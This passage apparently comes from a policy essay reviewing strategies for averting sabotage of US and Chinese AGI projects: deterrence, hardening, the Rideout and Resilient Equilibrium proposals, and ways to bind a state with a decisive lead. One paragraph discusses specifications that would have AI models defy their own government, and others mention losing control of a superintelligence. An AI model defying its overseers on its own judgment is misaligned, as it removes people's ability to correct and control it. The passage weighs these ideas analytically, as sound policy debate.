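The promise of retaliation is also weakest against the most likely attacks. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear forces do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but he is certain that some smaller or more ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Hardening has to protect against those attacks. Delaney suggests that people who want America to race should combine hardening and threats with commitments that convince China it will not be crushed.

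### Strategies that do not rely on sabotage

Mueller describes three approaches to averting an attack on AI development, which correspond to denial, punishment and inducement. The first, "protect and preempt", makes attacks less likely to succeed, through active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. It does not require a rival to believe any promise, but a state must pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The approach also includes striking a rival's means of attack first, which could start the war it is meant to prevent.

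"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. It is cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, but it raises the usual doubts about whether the country would actually retaliate, and it works badly when the victim cannot identify the attacker. Mueller adds that retaliation in kind would probably not be enough.

The third approach, "reassure and reward", makes peace more attractive. The United States and China could share some technology, allow their companies to collaborate, or be more open about their plans. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. A one-off reward gives its recipient no reason to keep a bargain afterwards.

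A government cannot pursue all of these approaches at once. It cannot both maximise its defences and stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack. Mueller favours measures that help with one approach without undermining the others, such as spare capacity and the ability to trace an attack to its source, neither of which threatens anyone. He also advises a leading state not to oversell the military value of AGI to a rival that already feels insecure. The government would lose nothing by avoiding such claims, but he concedes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to make them.

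*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that sabotage would disrupt less of its work. The United States would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they evolved, so that the adversary could not turn a lead in AI into successful aggression. It would neither try to win the AI race nor restrict its pace. Frelinger and Mueller were inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

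In the worked example, the first part of the Rideout strategy lowers the chance that a Chinese attack succeeds. The second lowers the loss the United States would suffer if China reached AGI first, which also makes the United States less tempted to attack Chinese projects. Neither part depends on a red line or on trust. However, American resilience does not make China safer from American AI. Chinese leaders might fear American AI more if measures to defeat AI-enabled weapons also worked against China's existing forces. The strategy also assumes that countermeasures can keep up with the threat, which is doubtful if a rival's research suddenly accelerates. It does not slow AI development, so other policies would have to deal with the danger that someone loses control of a superintelligence.

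Mazarr comes closer to giving up the threat. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would make the promise part of its official doctrine. He would support the promise with better intelligence on AI programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. That includes dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and preparing the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disasters. Each side would also keep the ability to retaliate. He thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, rather than on constant threats to do so.

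Mazarr's plan suits the slow, uneven progress he expects. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change everything, and a government that saw one coming might quickly abandon a promise not to attack. He argues that resilience would reduce this risk somewhat, because a country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. He also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. But if China adopted the same policy, each country would find it harder to see what the other was doing and to be reassured by it.

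### What could bind a state with a decisive lead

A threat of sabotage must come with an assurance that the target will be safe if it stops. The target might fear that its rival would attack anyway, as with the faulty machine, or would use the pause to overtake it. Suppose that if the American project stops for any reason, China has a 30 per cent chance of coming to dominate the United States, at a loss of 100. The United States would then halt only if it thought a missile strike at least 81 per cent likely, instead of 70. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. He thinks that attacking while continuing to race would likely provoke American escalation.

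A mutual halt would not settle what happens if one side later pulls ahead. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand to bind itself once it had a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put effective pressure on it. A Chinese promise would have the same problem. Treaties and official doctrines rely on that pressure, so they would be weakest once one side had a decisive advantage, which is when the other side would most need them.

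Nuclear weapons might make a promise unnecessary. If Fearon is right that AGI cannot free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, the weaker side could still protect itself. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons would restrain the leader only for a while, because a country without comparable AI could not improve its forces fast enough to keep them safe and would eventually lose its power. If so, the weaker side would have to use that time to catch up or negotiate.

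Delaney suggests that the United States build the promise into its AI. The specifications that set out how American models should behave could forbid them to help the United States overthrow foreign governments. The models would also have to block any attempt to create a new AI without this rule. Such a limit might outlast a change of president, but China would need proof that every powerful American model had the rule and would follow it. Scher and colleagues argue that today's training methods do not produce AI that anyone could trust that much. The rule would also require an AI to defy its own government, which is close to the loss of control that both countries fear. Delaney himself doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

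The leader might also leave its rival alone out of self-interest. Delaney points out that a state certain to win a confrontation can still decide it isn't worthwhile, especially if it would lose trade or divert resources from rapid growth at home. Shared control of AI could give the leader more to lose. Mueller thinks that even a multinational AI project that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if America's allies seemed able to moderate its behaviour. But the allies would have to control something that the United States could not quickly replace, such as chipmaking equipment, and a superintelligence might help to replace it.

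A promise not to seek a decisive lead is easier to believe than a promise not to abuse one. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a rising state could avoid being attacked by limiting the sources of its future strength. The equivalent for AI is a limit on chips, training and research that the rival can check. While the two sides remain close, each can punish a violation by resuming its own programme. That threat no longer deters a side that is far ahead, so the limit would have to take effect before either side gains such a lead.
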